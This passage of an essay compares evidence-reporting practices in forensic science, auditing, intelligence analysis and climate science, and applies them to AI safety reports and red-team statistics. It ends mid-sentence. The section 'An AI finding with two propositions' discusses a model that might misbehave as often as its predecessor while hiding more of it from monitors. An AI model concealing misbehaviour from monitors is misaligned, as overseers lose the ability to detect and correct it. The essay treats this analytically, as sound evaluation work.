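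ENFSI is stricter about numbers. Even a probability based on personal judgement has to be a figure between 0 and 1, and the report must indicate the likelihood ratio's order of magnitude. An expert who can't assign a ratio can't evaluate the finding. *Current state*, a review of how to assess DNA evidence, points out that the available guidelines don't make clear whether an expert should report in numbers or in words.

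Both organisations offer phrases to go with the numbers:

| Likelihood ratio | ENFSI's example: "the findings are..." | The Regulator's scale: "the observations are..." |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | slightly more probable | no more probable |
| 3 to 10 | slightly more probable | slightly more probable |
| 10 to 100 | more probable | more probable |
| 100 to 1,000 | appreciably more probable | much more probable |
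| 1,000 to 10,000 | much more probable | very much more probable |

ENFSI's scale continues to "exceedingly more probable" for ratios above a million. "Much more probable" can mean a ratio of 500 in London and 5,000 in a laboratory that follows ENFSI's example. The Regulator wants experts to show the whole scale beside their conclusion, which would at least let readers see which meaning applies. It also forbids converting the words back into a number.

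### The hair examiners

In 1981, somebody raped and robbed a woman in Washington. She identified Kirk Odom as the attacker, and an FBI specialist testified that a hair on her nightgown was consistent with his. Odom spent decades in prison. DNA testing about thirty years later showed that the hair wasn't his, and a judge overturned his conviction in 2012.

Odom's was one of three such exonerations between 2009 and 2012 that helped persuade the FBI and the Justice Department to review old hair testimony with the Innocence Project and the National Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers (NACDL). According to NACDL's *Microscopic Hair Comparison Analysis Review Project*, the FBI had identified nearly 3,000 cases in which its examiners had testified or written reports, and had reviewed about 500 of them by March 2015. In 268 of the reviewed cases, an examiner had testified against the defendant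 at trial, and the reviewers found erroneous statements in 257 of them (96%). At least 35 of the defendants had been sentenced to death, and the reviewers found errors in 33 of those cases.

Almost every examiner had made such statements. NACDL counts 26 of 27, while ABA Journal's *Flawed FBI hair testimony was widespread in criminal cases before 2000* gives 26 of 28.

Wisconsin Watch's *Hair analysis* (2017) reports that examiners had overstated their findings. Some said or implied that a hair could have come from only one person, and others attached a statistical weight to the comparison. They had no basis for either claim. In 2009, the National Academy of Sciences had found no accepted statistics on how often particular features of hair occur in the population. Without them, nobody could say how probable it was that a stranger's hair would look the same, which is the second half of the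 likelihood ratio.

The 96% describes flaws in the testimony, not how many hairs came from somebody else or how many defendants were innocent, since an examiner can overstate the case against a guilty person. The reviewed trials may differ from the rest, because the reviewers had trouble finding transcripts of cases at least 15 years old and often 30 or more. Even so, when nearly all of an institution's experts make the same kind of mistake for decades, the cause is probably their training and the lack of a rule against it.

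ENFSI published its guideline the month before these results, so the FBI review can't have prompted it. ENFSI wanted to standardise reports that varied between European laboratories, and the Regulator likewise refers to longstanding inconsistencies. The hair cases show how much harm those inconsistencies can do when nobody checks an expert's wording against the data.

### Measuring how often examiners are wrong

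Careful wording doesn't help if the method is unreliable. After the 2009 criticism of forensic science, President Obama asked his council of science advisers, PCAST, what else scientists could do. PCAST's *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016) called for clear standards of validity and for tests of whether particular methods meet them. It examined methods that compare features, such as fingerprints, hair, bitemarks and marks on bullets.

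PCAST wanted experimental evidence that a method was "foundationally valid". According to *On the Continuum of Foundational Validity* (Quigley-McBride and Blackall, 2025), this meant that the same examiner would reach the same answer twice, different examiners would agree, and the answers would be accurate under conditions like those of real cases. An examiner's long experience could not replace such tests. *Surveying practicing firearm examiners* describes a survey of 183 forensic examiners in which some thought a false match was impossible and others thought it happened half the time. In that survey, 79% couldn't cite a source for their estimates.

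PCAST relied mainly on "black-box" studies, in which researchers give examiners samples whose source is known and record only the examiners' answers. It had two such studies for fingerprints, one by the FBI and one by the Miami-Dade police. The figures below are for prints from different people.

| Study | False matches | Observed rate | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI, 2011 | 6 of 3,628 | 1 in 604 | 1 in 306 |
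| Miami-Dade, 2014 | 42 of 995 | 1 in 24 | 1 in 18 |
| Miami-Dade, without clerical errors | 7 of 960 | 1 in 137 | 1 in 73 |

The upper bound of 1 in 306 allows for chance. If the true rate in the FBI study's setting were higher, a study of that size would produce six or fewer false matches less than 5% of the time.

According to the Federalist Society's *White House Science Squad Blasts Forensics*, PCAST accepted fingerprint comparison as foundationally valid but thought many jurors would be surprised by its error rates, which could be as high as 1 in 306 or 1 in 18. PCAST did not accept bitemark analysis as valid, and examiners couldn't even agree on whether an injury was a human bite.

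Error rates limit how large a likelihood ratio can be. If examiners wrongly report a match for 1 in 306 pairs of prints from different people, a reported match can be at most 306 times as probable when the prints come from the same person as when they don't, however rare the pattern of ridges is. With prior odds of 1 to 10,000, the probability that the suspect left the print would then be at most about 3%. With a false-match rate of 1 in 18, the ratio would be at most 18. ENFSI similarly notes that the match probability laboratories often report for DNA leaves out the chance of a laboratory error.

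Critics thought PCAST's rates were too high. Kaminar, writing for Texas prosecutors, objects that the studies didn't let a second examiner verify the results, although nearly all accredited laboratories do. This is a good reason to expect fewer errors in practice, but only a study with verification could show how many fewer. The 1 in 18 is particularly unfavourable because it comes from the worse of the two studies, includes an allowance for sampling error and counts clerical errors, which would still mislead a jury if they reached a courtroom.

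Kaminar also argues that the studies measured individual analysts, not the discipline. A later firearms study, *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners* (Monson, Smith and Peters, 2022), had 173 volunteers make 8,640 comparisons and estimated false-positive rates of 0.656% for bullets and 0.933% for cartridge cases. A small number of examiners made most of the errors, so the average overstates the error rate of most examiners and greatly understates that of a few. A defendant needs to know which group the examiner who testified against him belongs to.

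Even the average error rate depends on how researchers count "inconclusive" answers. In a study of handwriting, examiners wrongly attributed samples to the same writer in 114 of 3,713 decisions, or 3.1%. Kukucka (2022), in *On the (mis)calculation of forensic science error rates*, objected that the 3,713 decisions included "inconclusive" answers, which were in effect counted as correct. Without them, the rate is 114 in 3,166, or 3.6%. The difference would be far larger in a test where examiners answered "inconclusive" on most of the hard comparisons.

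Examiners also sometimes change their decisions when they compare the same prints again. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) retested 72 examiners on some of the same pairs of prints after about seven months. The examiners repeated 89.1% of their identifications, and most of the decisions they changed became inconclusive.

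Quigley-McBride and Blackall think PCAST judged fingerprint evidence too favorably. Only one of the two studies PCAST relied on had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, and by their count there has been just one similar study since. They accept that examiners can be very accurate. But examiners don't follow one standard method, so a study that finds a low error rate can't show which method produced it or whether another laboratory uses that method.

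### Are likelihood ratios too exact, or too hard to understand?

A likelihood ratio can make a guess look like a measurement. In Cuellar's example, based on a real murder case, police found a zipper pull tab in a suspect's backyard that was consistent with the victim's jacket. A witness said 5 million such zippers were made for the state. To calculate a ratio, Cuellar also needed the number of pull tabs of other kinds, and guessed 500 million. About 1 in 101 tabs that didn't come from the victim's jacket would then be consistent with it, so the ratio is 101.

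If Cuellar had guessed 5 billion, the ratio would have been 1,001, and the evidence would have moved from "moderately strong" to "strong" support on ENFSI's scale. Yet the probability that the tab came from the jacket would have stayed the same, so the ratio alone would have given a jury more information about the guess than about the suspect. The larger guess raises the ratio tenfold but lowers the prior odds tenfold, because it adds tabs that might have been in the backyard. Under either guess, the victim's tab is one of about 5 million that fit.

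ENFSI says experts should disclose what their probabilities are based on and recalculate the ratio with other plausible values. Thompson and colleagues, quoted by Cuellar, go further and argue that examiners who don't know enough to assess the probabilities don't know enough to evaluate the evidence at all. This is a strong argument against using words instead of a ratio, because "strong support" depends on the same unknown probabilities. But it is a reason for experts to give fewer opinions, and it doesn't make a guessed ratio any better.

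There is some evidence that stating a conclusion in words can hide an overstatement. *Do evaluative statements in facial identification overstate the strength of the evidence?* compares face examiners' conclusions with ratios calculated from their collective answers. For one pair of photographs, most examiners chose "strong support" for the same person, but the calculated ratio was about 27. That is "moderate" support on ENFSI's 2015 scale, where "strong" starts at 1,000. One pair of photographs doesn't show how common such overstatement is.

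Lund and Iyer, two other critics whom Cuellar discusses, object to giving jurors a ratio at all. They argue that Bayesian reasoning doesn't justify replacing one's own likelihood ratio with somebody else's, and that an expert should give jurors the information they need to form their own ratios. Cuellar keeps the expert's ratio but accepts that the question needs more work. A juror can't do much with raw data about glass fragments, so the most useful report probably contains both the ratio and the reasons for it.

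Jurors may also misread the ratio, taking "1,000 times more probable" to mean that the suspect is 1,000 times more likely to be guilty than innocent, which is the prosecutor's fallacy again. They may hear "weak support" for the prosecution as support for the defence, although it means the findings slightly favour the prosecution. ENFSI asks experts to add an explanation where this could happen. The Forensic Science Regulator suggests a standard paragraph explaining that the level of support doesn't make one proposition more likely to be true than the other, but cites no study of whether jurors understand it.

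Cuellar accepts that lay people can find likelihood ratios difficult, and reports that experts haven't agreed on the best way to express a conclusion, partly because they don't know how their audience understands the options. Many examiners still give categorical answers such as "identification" or "exclusion", as *Advancing a paradigm shift in evaluation of forensic evidence* describes. Such answers are easy for jurors to follow but leave no room for doubt about the source. Part of the problem in the hair cases was probably that jurors understood what the examiners told them.

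### An AI finding with two propositions

In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, but its misbehaviour may also have been harder to detect. A forensic scientist would therefore compare two propositions:

- Astra misbehaves about half as often as Sol, and the monitors catch the same share of each model's misbehaviour.
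- Astra misbehaves as often as Sol, but the monitors catch a smaller share of it.

The restated finding would begin with the observation, the number of flags for each model. It would then state how many times more probable that result is under the first proposition than under the second. The report would also list its assumptions, such as that both models did the same tasks under the same monitors. The developer could no longer conclude "Astra is safer" from the flags without explaining why the second proposition fits them less well.

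To do that, the developer would need to know what share of each model's misbehaviour the monitors catch. Suppose they caught 80% of Sol's and 40% of Astra's. If the two models misbehaved equally often, Astra would get half as many flags. The result would then be about as probable under either proposition, so the likelihood ratio would be close to 1 and the flags would not help the developer choose between the propositions.

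Nobody yet has these percentages for misbehaviour that a model hides on its own initiative. Testers can tell a model to misbehave and count how often the monitors detect it, much as researchers test fingerprint examiners with prints from known fingers. But a model told to evade a monitor may do it more or less skilfully than one that decides to. Nobody knows the prior odds either, meaning how often a newer model is better behaved rather than only better at hiding misbehaviour. For now, an evaluator could report the comparison only in words, and the Regulator's rules would require them to add that they chose those words based on experience alone.

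## How do auditors, intelligence analysts and climate scientists document their conclusions?

Auditors, intelligence analysts and climate scientists all have rules for recording how they get from evidence to a conclusion, but the three professions differ a great deal in who may read the record. A shareholder who relies on an audit can't count the stock in the company's warehouses, and a president who relies on an intelligence assessment can't question an informant in Baghdad. People who rely on these professions also rarely have anyone to review the record for them, whereas a defendant's lawyer can often get a forensic laboratory's case file and ask another scientist to go through it.

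### The auditor's file

An auditor checks a company's accounts and gives an opinion on whether they present its finances fairly. Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created this regulator in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, turned out to have shredded Enron documents.

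PCAOB's *AS 1105* requires "sufficient appropriate audit evidence" for the opinion. Sufficiency is the quantity of the evidence, and appropriateness is its quality, meaning its relevance and reliability. Auditors need more evidence where the risk of a misstatement is higher, but they can't make up for poor evidence by collecting more of the same. For example, a letter sent directly from the bank to the auditor is better evidence of a company's bank balances than forty pages typed up by the company, because evidence is generally more reliable when it comes from an independent source and reaches the auditor directly.

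Some of the standard's other rules would be awkward for AI developers. Asking a company's staff is never enough by itself to show whether an internal control works. Anthropic's survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6 was evidence of this kind. Watching staff at work also has limited value because people may work differently when an auditor is present, a problem similar to evaluation awareness in AI models. Auditors who pick items because they look suspicious can't project the results to the rest. Similarly, a red team that tries only the most promising attacks can't use its success rate to estimate how often a model fails in ordinary use.

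A second standard, PCAOB's *AS 1215*, covers the written record. In the version effective 15 December 2026, the file must contain enough information for an experienced auditor with no prior connection to the engagement to understand the work, the evidence and the conclusions. This auditor must also be able to tell who did the work, who reviewed it, and when. "Experienced" means that they understand auditing and have studied the company's industry. In the standard's background notes, the board credits the idea to the US General Accounting Office, which had a similar test for government audits.

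An audit team that tests a sample of sales invoices has to record in its file which invoices it tested, not just that it found no problems. For instance, the team might record that it started with number 452 and took every 40th invoice after it. Another auditor could then pull the same invoices and check them.

The file must also include any findings on significant matters that contradict the team's final conclusion, and what the team did in response. A team member who disagrees with the conclusion should record the disagreement. The team has to assemble the complete file within 14 days of releasing its report and keep it for seven years. After those 14 days nobody may delete anything, and anyone who adds a document must give their name, the date and the reason. If the team later appears to have skipped a step, the auditor needs more than an explanation from memory to show that somebody did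 it. These rules make it hard to improve the argument after something has gone wrong.

The auditor gives shareholders only a report, which contains the opinion and, for most larger companies, a short description of the matters that were hardest to judge.

### Do auditors keep to these rules?

PCAOB inspectors read the files of selected audits and publish a report on each firm. The figure that people usually quote is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency. This means that the inspectors think the firm lacked sufficient appropriate evidence for its opinion when it issued it. For 2025, inspectors examined parts of 780 audits, with the results that Jha (2026), in *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*, reports:

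| Audit firms | Deficient in 2024 | Deficient in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |
| The Big Four in the US | 20% | 8% |
| US firms outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| US firms outside the networks with 100 or fewer listed clients | 53% | 32% |
| Foreign firms in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other foreign firms | 76% | 58% |

The rates vary widely between firms. Among the six largest, they range from 5% at both Deloitte and Ernst & Young to 34% at BDO, according to Flook's *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (2026). Inspectors choose audits largely by risk, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. Audits of brokerage firms, which the PCAOB reports on separately, did much worse. Of those inspected in 2025, 66% had faults, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged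 for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

A deficient audit can still reach the right answer. The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ), which represents the auditing profession, stresses this in *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), noting that only one of 312 inspected audits led the company to restate its accounts. This is only partly reassuring, because a company restates its accounts only if somebody finds the error, and an auditor with too little evidence is less likely to find it.

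The Big Four's improvement is also hard to interpret. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) puts the odds that chance alone explains the fall from 20% to 8% at about 1 in 14,000. The remaining explanations are better auditing, a different choice of audits or a more lenient regulator. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees the PCAOB, had recently replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget. Firms can also confidentially review a draft of their inspection report and ask the board to change it. The four final reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, which would make sense if the board had removed findings at some firms' request.

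The post admits that this is speculation, but argues that it is no more speculative than the idea that four firms transformed themselves at once. Jha reports that in October 2026 the PCAOB's chairman said the regulator was still trying to identify what had produced the results. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports the opposite trend worldwide. Regulators had findings on 26% of inspected audits in 2022 and 35% in 2025, though they don't all count findings as the PCAOB does. An investor who wants to know whether auditors have enough evidence therefore has to trust a second document whose evidence is also secret.

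### Iraq's missing weapons

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies gave the country's leaders a joint judgement on Iraq's weapons, called a National Intelligence Estimate. They concluded that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme, and expressed "high confidence" that it was continuing, and in some areas expanding, its weapons programmes. The United States and its allies invaded in March 2003, and inspectors then found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme.

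Much of the case on biological weapons came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who claimed to have worked on mobile laboratories. German intelligence held him and passed on his claims, but wouldn't let American officers question him. Some officials doubted him, but the estimate's readers didn't learn how serious those doubts were. Curveball later admitted that he had made up the story.

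The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded in 2004 that most of the estimate's major key judgements either overstated the underlying intelligence or weren't supported by it. The committee also described "layering", in which analysts built new judgements on old ones without carrying the uncertainty forward. In the terms of a safety case, they treated inductive steps as deductive. The estimate did record some dissent, including the view of Energy Department experts that the aluminium tubes Iraq was buying were for rockets and not for enriching uranium. But the agencies cut many of the caveats, including phrases such as "we judge", from the public version.

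Congress responded with a 2004 law on how agencies should review their analysis, and Intelligence Community Directive 203 followed in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) issued the current text, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015 and has since made technical amendments. Several of the directive's requirements address the intelligence failures over Iraq.

| Problem in the 2002 estimate | Requirement in Directive 203 |
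|---|---|
| Readers didn't know how weak the evidence from Curveball was | Describe the quality and credibility of sources, including their access, motives and possible bias |
| Analysts took it for granted that Iraq had kept its weapons | Separate information from assumptions and judgements, and explain what follows if a crucial assumption is wrong |
| Analysts gave too little thought to whether Iraq had destroyed them | Assess plausible alternatives, and name signs that would make them more or less likely |
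| "High confidence" had no clear definition | Explain the basis for the uncertainty in each major judgement |

The second row concerns a fault that analysts can easily miss in their own work. Iraq had hidden weapons from inspectors before, so when analysts saw little evidence of weapons in 2002, they could take this as a sign that the weapons were well hidden. If they had written "we assume that Iraq kept its weapons after 1991" beside the judgement, a reader could at least have asked what would show the assumption to be false.

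A companion rule, Directive 206, covers citations. *Show Your Work*, by pangearesearch, explains that analysts must add a numbered endnote whenever they cite a source directly or a judgement depends on one, including for alternative hypotheses and confidence levels. They should cite the most original source that gives the information in a usable form. Directive 203 also strongly encourages a short summary of the strengths and weaknesses of the sources as a whole, which should identify the ones that matter most to the main judgements. An honest summary of the sources on the biological weapons would have had to give Curveball a prominent place.

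Analysts must also keep likelihood separate from confidence. Likelihood is how probable an event is, and confidence is how good the basis for that estimate is. Suppose an analyst thinks a country will "likely" test a missile this year, but the only evidence is one intercepted phone call. The analyst should state the likelihood and the low confidence in separate sentences, because a reader who saw them in the same sentence could take "low confidence" to mean that the test probably won't happen.

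The distinction between likelihood and confidence is harder to apply in practice than in theory. "The country will almost certainly test a missile, and we have low confidence in this" hardly makes sense, because weak evidence can't justify near certainty. The two scales measure different things, but they aren't independent. ODNI gives percentages for likelihood but doesn't define high, moderate or low confidence, and agencies still disagreed about how to assign confidence levels years after the 2015 revision.

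### From the climate summary to the chapter

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), a United Nations body, also uses both scales. Volunteer scientists from around the world assess published studies for the IPCC, which does no research of its own. They write long chapters about the studies and then draft a Summary for Policymakers, which governments approve line by line.

Each chapter of an IPCC report must contain a "traceable account" for each key finding, a written explanation of how the scientists judged the evidence and decided how certain they were. The rules come from a 2010 guidance note by Mastrandrea and colleagues, which the IPCC still used for its most recent full assessment, completed in 2023. The scientists rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency, and rate the agreement as low, medium or high. They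 then use these two ratings to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high.

There is no formula for the last step. More evidence and more agreement should go with more confidence, but two teams could give the same pair of ratings different levels, so the account has to explain the choice. If the scientists can express the uncertainty as a probability, they also use a likelihood term, which implies high or very high confidence unless they state otherwise. These terms don't mean the same in a climate report as in an intelligence assessment:

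| Term | US intelligence | IPCC |
|---|---|---|
| Almost (or virtually) certain | 95–99% | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | 90–100% |
| Likely | 55–80% | 66–100% |
| Roughly even chance (or about as likely as not) | 45–55% | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | 0–10% |

An official who reads both kinds of report would need to keep the table at hand, but few readers do. Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) asked people what probabilities phrases in IPCC reports stood for, and the answers were typically much closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the percentages beside the words brought the answers closer to the intended meanings.

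The IPCC's 2021 report on the physical science contains a conclusion that readers can trace all the way to its evidence. According to paragraph A.1.5 of its summary, human influence is very likely the main driver of the worldwide retreat of glaciers since the 1990s. Section numbers in curly brackets refer readers to several sections, including section 3.4, on snow and ice. Its pages on glaciers give the earlier IPCC conclusion, the newer studies and the scientists' reasons for their verdict. One of these studies, by Marzeion and colleagues (2014), estimated that human activity caused about a quarter of glacier mass loss between 1851 and 2010, but about 69% of it between 1991 and 2010. That explains why the summary's claim begins in the 1990s.

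The same paragraph reports only "limited evidence, with medium agreement" of human influence on the loss of Antarctic ice, and the scientists gave no likelihood for it. A reader can see on the same page that this claim has much less support than the other.

### Himalayan glaciers and the year 2035

The IPCC's 2007 report on the effects of climate change gave a date for the loss of the Himalayan glaciers that no published study supported. In the chapter on Asia, the scientists wrote that the glaciers had a very high likelihood of disappearing by 2035 if the warming continued at its current rate. They cited a 2005 report by WWF, a conservation charity. WWF had relied on a 1999 article in the magazine *New Scientist*, which was based on comments by an Indian glaciologist, Syed Hasnain.

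Cogley and colleagues traced this history in a 2010 letter to *Science*. They also found a likely source for the chapter's next sentence, in which the glaciers shrink from 500,000 to 100,000 square kilometres by 2035. In a 1996 report, the Russian glaciologist Vladimir Kotlyakov had given the same two areas, but for all glaciers outside the polar regions and for the year 2350. The Himalayan glaciers cover only a few tens of thousands of square kilometres.

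The chapter did have a citation, but its writers hadn't traced it back to its origin. The rule in Directive 206 about the most original source might have prevented the error, because anyone who looked for Hasnain's study would have discovered that there wasn't one. Some reviewers had questioned the passage before publication. The InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies that examined the IPCC's procedures in 2010, found that the chapter's writers hadn't dealt with these comments properly.

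The date never reached the Summary for Policymakers. The IPCC withdrew it in January 2010, more than two years after publication, which is slow for a mistake that specialists could see was absurd. Still, outsiders could trace the mistake to its source because every document in the citation chain was public. If the footnote had cited a confidential communication, they could have shown that the date was implausible but not where it came from.

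The InterAcademy Council also criticised some of the confidence levels. In the summary of the same report, scientists had attached "high confidence" to statements that had little evidence behind them or were so vague that they would be hard to disprove. For example, a claim that climate change "could affect" a region's farming is nearly always true, so a farmer can't use its high confidence rating to judge how large the effect will be or when it will come.

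### Who checks, and what does failure cost?

| | Auditors | Intelligence analysts | IPCC scientists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may see the evidence? | The audit firm and its regulators | People with security clearance, and some of them see only a description of the source | Anyone who can get hold of the cited studies |
| Who checks? | A reviewer in the firm, then PCAOB inspectors for selected audits | The agency's own evaluators, ODNI and sometimes Congress | Outside experts and governments, who comment on the drafts |
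| What happens to contrary evidence? | It stays in the file, with the team's response | Analysts must acknowledge it, and tell readers about major disagreements between agencies | The chapter discusses it, and it lowers the agreement rating |
| What does a failure cost? | Fines, lawsuits and lost clients | Official inquiries, and new rules for everyone | A public correction and a loss of trust |

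Far more people check the IPCC's reports than check audits or intelligence assessments. Reviewers submitted about 78,000 comments on the drafts of the 2021 report, and the IPCC published them with the scientists' replies. But an error about Himalayan glaciers got through a similar process in 2007, so the number of comments matters less than whether somebody makes the writers answer the good ones. The IPCC gives this job to review editors, who are separate from each chapter's writers.

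Auditors have the most to lose personally, because American regulators can fine them and bar them from auditing listed companies. In practice, the threat varies with politics. The Brattle Group's *Brattle Report Finds Auditor Enforcement Fell Sharply in 2025 Amid Leadership Turnover* (2026) counts 39 enforcement actions against auditors in 2025, a third fewer than in 2024. Penalties fell 66% to $17.9 million, and firms and individuals outside the United States accounted for 93% of that total.

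The PCAOB also uses the threat of publicity to push firms to act quickly. By law, it must keep any criticisms of a firm's quality control private unless the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months, as PCAOB (2026) explains in its report on KPMG. This means an investor never learns about a weakness that a firm corrected in time, even if it affected an audit the investor had relied on.

Analysts can take a complaint about biased or politicised analysis to an ombuds, an official who handles such complaints in confidence. ODNI's ombuds must hold no other post there, but reports to one of its senior officials. Analysts rarely face personal consequences for a wrong judgement, with good reason, because an analyst who feared punishment for every mistake would write only what nobody could later prove wrong. ODNI tells analysts not to avoid difficult judgements to reduce the risk of being wrong.

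### What carries over to AI reports

AI developers whose evidence has to stay secret could adopt most of the auditors' filing practices now, because AS 1215 requires only that the file make sense to a qualified outsider, not that the public see it. The closing date would be especially useful. If nobody could alter the file after release, a reviewer could distinguish what the company knew at the time from what it learned later, such as from the months of public use that helped reassure METR about Claude Opus 4.6.

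Intelligence agencies have more practice at writing for readers who can't see their sources. A developer can describe a secret test without printing its questions, as an analyst describes an informant without naming him. For its private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, Anthropic could have said who wrote the questions, whether those people had worked with dangerous pathogens, how the answers were checked and how much its conclusion depended on the result. US Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to explain how a major judgement differs from the last one they published. Under that rule, a developer would have to explain in its system card when it had changed its mind about a test, and why.

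The IPCC's practice of citing section numbers would work even with redactions. A developer could put "see 4.2" after a claim in its summary, and section 4.2 could redact the evidence but state what kind it is. Readers would then know that the claim had a basis, and a reviewer with access to the full text would know where to find it.

Other features depend on institutions that AI doesn't have. PCAOB inspectors don't need an audit firm's permission to open its files, whereas METR sees what companies agree to show it, and current AI laws don't provide for comparable routine inspections. An auditor can write to a client's bank to confirm its balances, but a developer's most important evidence often comes from its own staff and computers, and there may be no outside party who can confirm it. The idea of an "experienced auditor" also depends partly on accountants' shared training and standards.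 Two equally experienced AI evaluators might disagree about how much elicitation a test needs, so a file that satisfied one might not satisfy the other.

The dissents in the Iraq estimate came from separate agencies that had seen much of the same intelligence and did not answer to the CIA. A dissenter on a developer's own safety team has the same employer as the colleagues they disagree with. A second outside reviewer with full access would more closely resemble those dissenting agencies.

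Agreement in the IPCC's sense is the hardest practice to apply to AI safety cases, because it requires several groups to have studied the same question independently. Ghosh and colleagues found that independent checks of AI test results are rare. If a developer ran its own tests and nobody has repeated them, it can still rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, but instead of rating agreement it should write that there is only one study.

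## How much can a statistical result prove, and what must be reported with it?

Much of the evidence in an AI safety case consists of rates, such as 4 networks solved out of 40 or no harmful answers to 520 prompts. A reader can check the claim that a model once broke into a network by reading one transcript, but one transcript can't show that the model gives a harmful answer less than once in a thousand requests. Even a reader who read all 520 transcripts and found no harmful answers would still need to know how the testers chose the prompts, what they counted, how they scored the answers and which results they left out.

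The choice of sample can change a measured rate even when the system stays the same. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a hypothetical image classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs reports an accuracy of 94%, while one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs reports 86%. In Germany, which has about four cats for every three dogs, the classifier's accuracy would be 90.7%. Both testers counted correctly, and either could get 90.7% by reweighting the results, but only if they knew the real mix of animals.

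AI developers rarely know the real mix of attacks. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026), a preprint from the research lab of the security company APIsec, compared two widely used sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 queries from real users. The harmful prompts resembled each other more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The queries came from ordinary use, so the prompts might still be a fair sample of what attackers write. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

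The denominator of a failure rate should be chosen as carefully as the sample. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reports that on 4 of 328 prompts the model gave a response judged more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a 95% interval from 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and Kaur points out that it didn't report how many were harmful. The rate per response could have been anywhere from 0.24%, if each of the four prompts produced one harmful response, to 1.2%, if all five were harmful each time. Because users receive individual responses, this rate matters more to a decision about release than the rate per prompt.

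### What a clean result rules out

Suppose that a model fails on any one prompt with probability p, and that the prompts are independent. It gets through one prompt without failing with probability 1 − p, and through n prompts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper bound is the value of p at which a clean result, meaning no observed failures, would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

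For 299 prompts this gives just under 1%. If the model failed on 1% of prompts, fewer than one in twenty such tests would show no failures, and 299 is the smallest number of prompts for which that is true.

For small p, the natural logarithm of 1 − p is close to −p, and the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the bound is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Three hundred clean trials give a bound of about 1%, and three thousand give about 0.1%.

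A 95% upper bound on the failure rate limits what the developer can claim from the test alone. If 520 prompts produce no failures, the bound is 0.57%, so the result is compatible with up to about 5,700 failures in a million similar requests. The bound isn't an estimate of the true rate, which could be zero. A bound of 1% also doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the rate is below 1%. Reading it that way repeats the prosecutor's fallacy, because the chance also depends on how plausible each rate was before the test.

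### Prompts that come in families

The formula assumes independent trials, but testers often write a few dozen basic requests and then vary the wording of each. A model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others, so the tenth version adds less information than the first.

The standard correction divides the number of prompts by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of prompts in each group and ρ is the correlation within a group. A ρ of 0 means that the outcome for one prompt doesn't help predict the others in its group, and a ρ of 1 means that all prompts in a group have the same outcome. With 500 prompts in 50 groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The effective sample size is 500 ÷ 5.5, or about 91 independent prompts.

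Effective sample size measures how precisely a test estimates a rate, and it is only a rough guide to a clean result. Kaur therefore advises against putting it into the exact formula, and recommends methods that model the correlation directly. One of them, the beta-binomial model, gives each group its own failure rate. The possible bounds for a clean result on these 500 prompts are:

| Treatment of the 500 prompts | 95% upper bound |
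|---|---|
| As 500 independent prompts | 0.6% |
| Beta-binomial model, correlation 0.5 | 2.0% |
| As 91 independent prompts | 3.2% |

The penalty depends on the model of correlation, but a developer who ignored the groups would understate the bound by at least a factor of three.

A clean result also makes ρ impossible to estimate, because there are no failures to check for clustering. Kaur proposes that developers estimate the correlation from the test itself or state an upper limit for it. After a clean result they can only state a limit, perhaps using an older model's failures on some of the same prompts.

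Dependence is strongest when a human expert attacks the model and adjusts each message to the last reply. An expert who sends a hundred messages this way has run one trial. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favour by counting those messages as a hundred trials.

### How much should a clean result change anyone's mind?

Readers usually want to know whether the result should make them more confident, and for that they need a rival hypothesis. Kaur uses the likelihood ratio, as forensic scientists do, and compares a model with a worrying failure rate to one that fails half as often. For a clean result the ratio is:

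likelihood ratio = [(1 − higher rate) ÷ (1 − lower rate)]ⁿ

If passing a test means having no failures on 520 prompts, a model that fails on 1 in 1,000 prompts is (0.999 ÷ 0.9995)⁵²⁰, or 0.77, times as likely to pass as one that fails on 1 in 2,000. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence at all, and this ratio is close to 1 because either model would probably pass. Someone who thought the two rates equally likely before the test should put the chance of the higher one at 44% after a pass.

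A clean result is much more informative about common failures. If the rates are 1 in 100 and 1 in 200, then 138 prompts are enough to halve the odds of the higher rate, and 520 prompts cut them by a factor of about 14. Kaur's figures show how quickly the required number of prompts grows:

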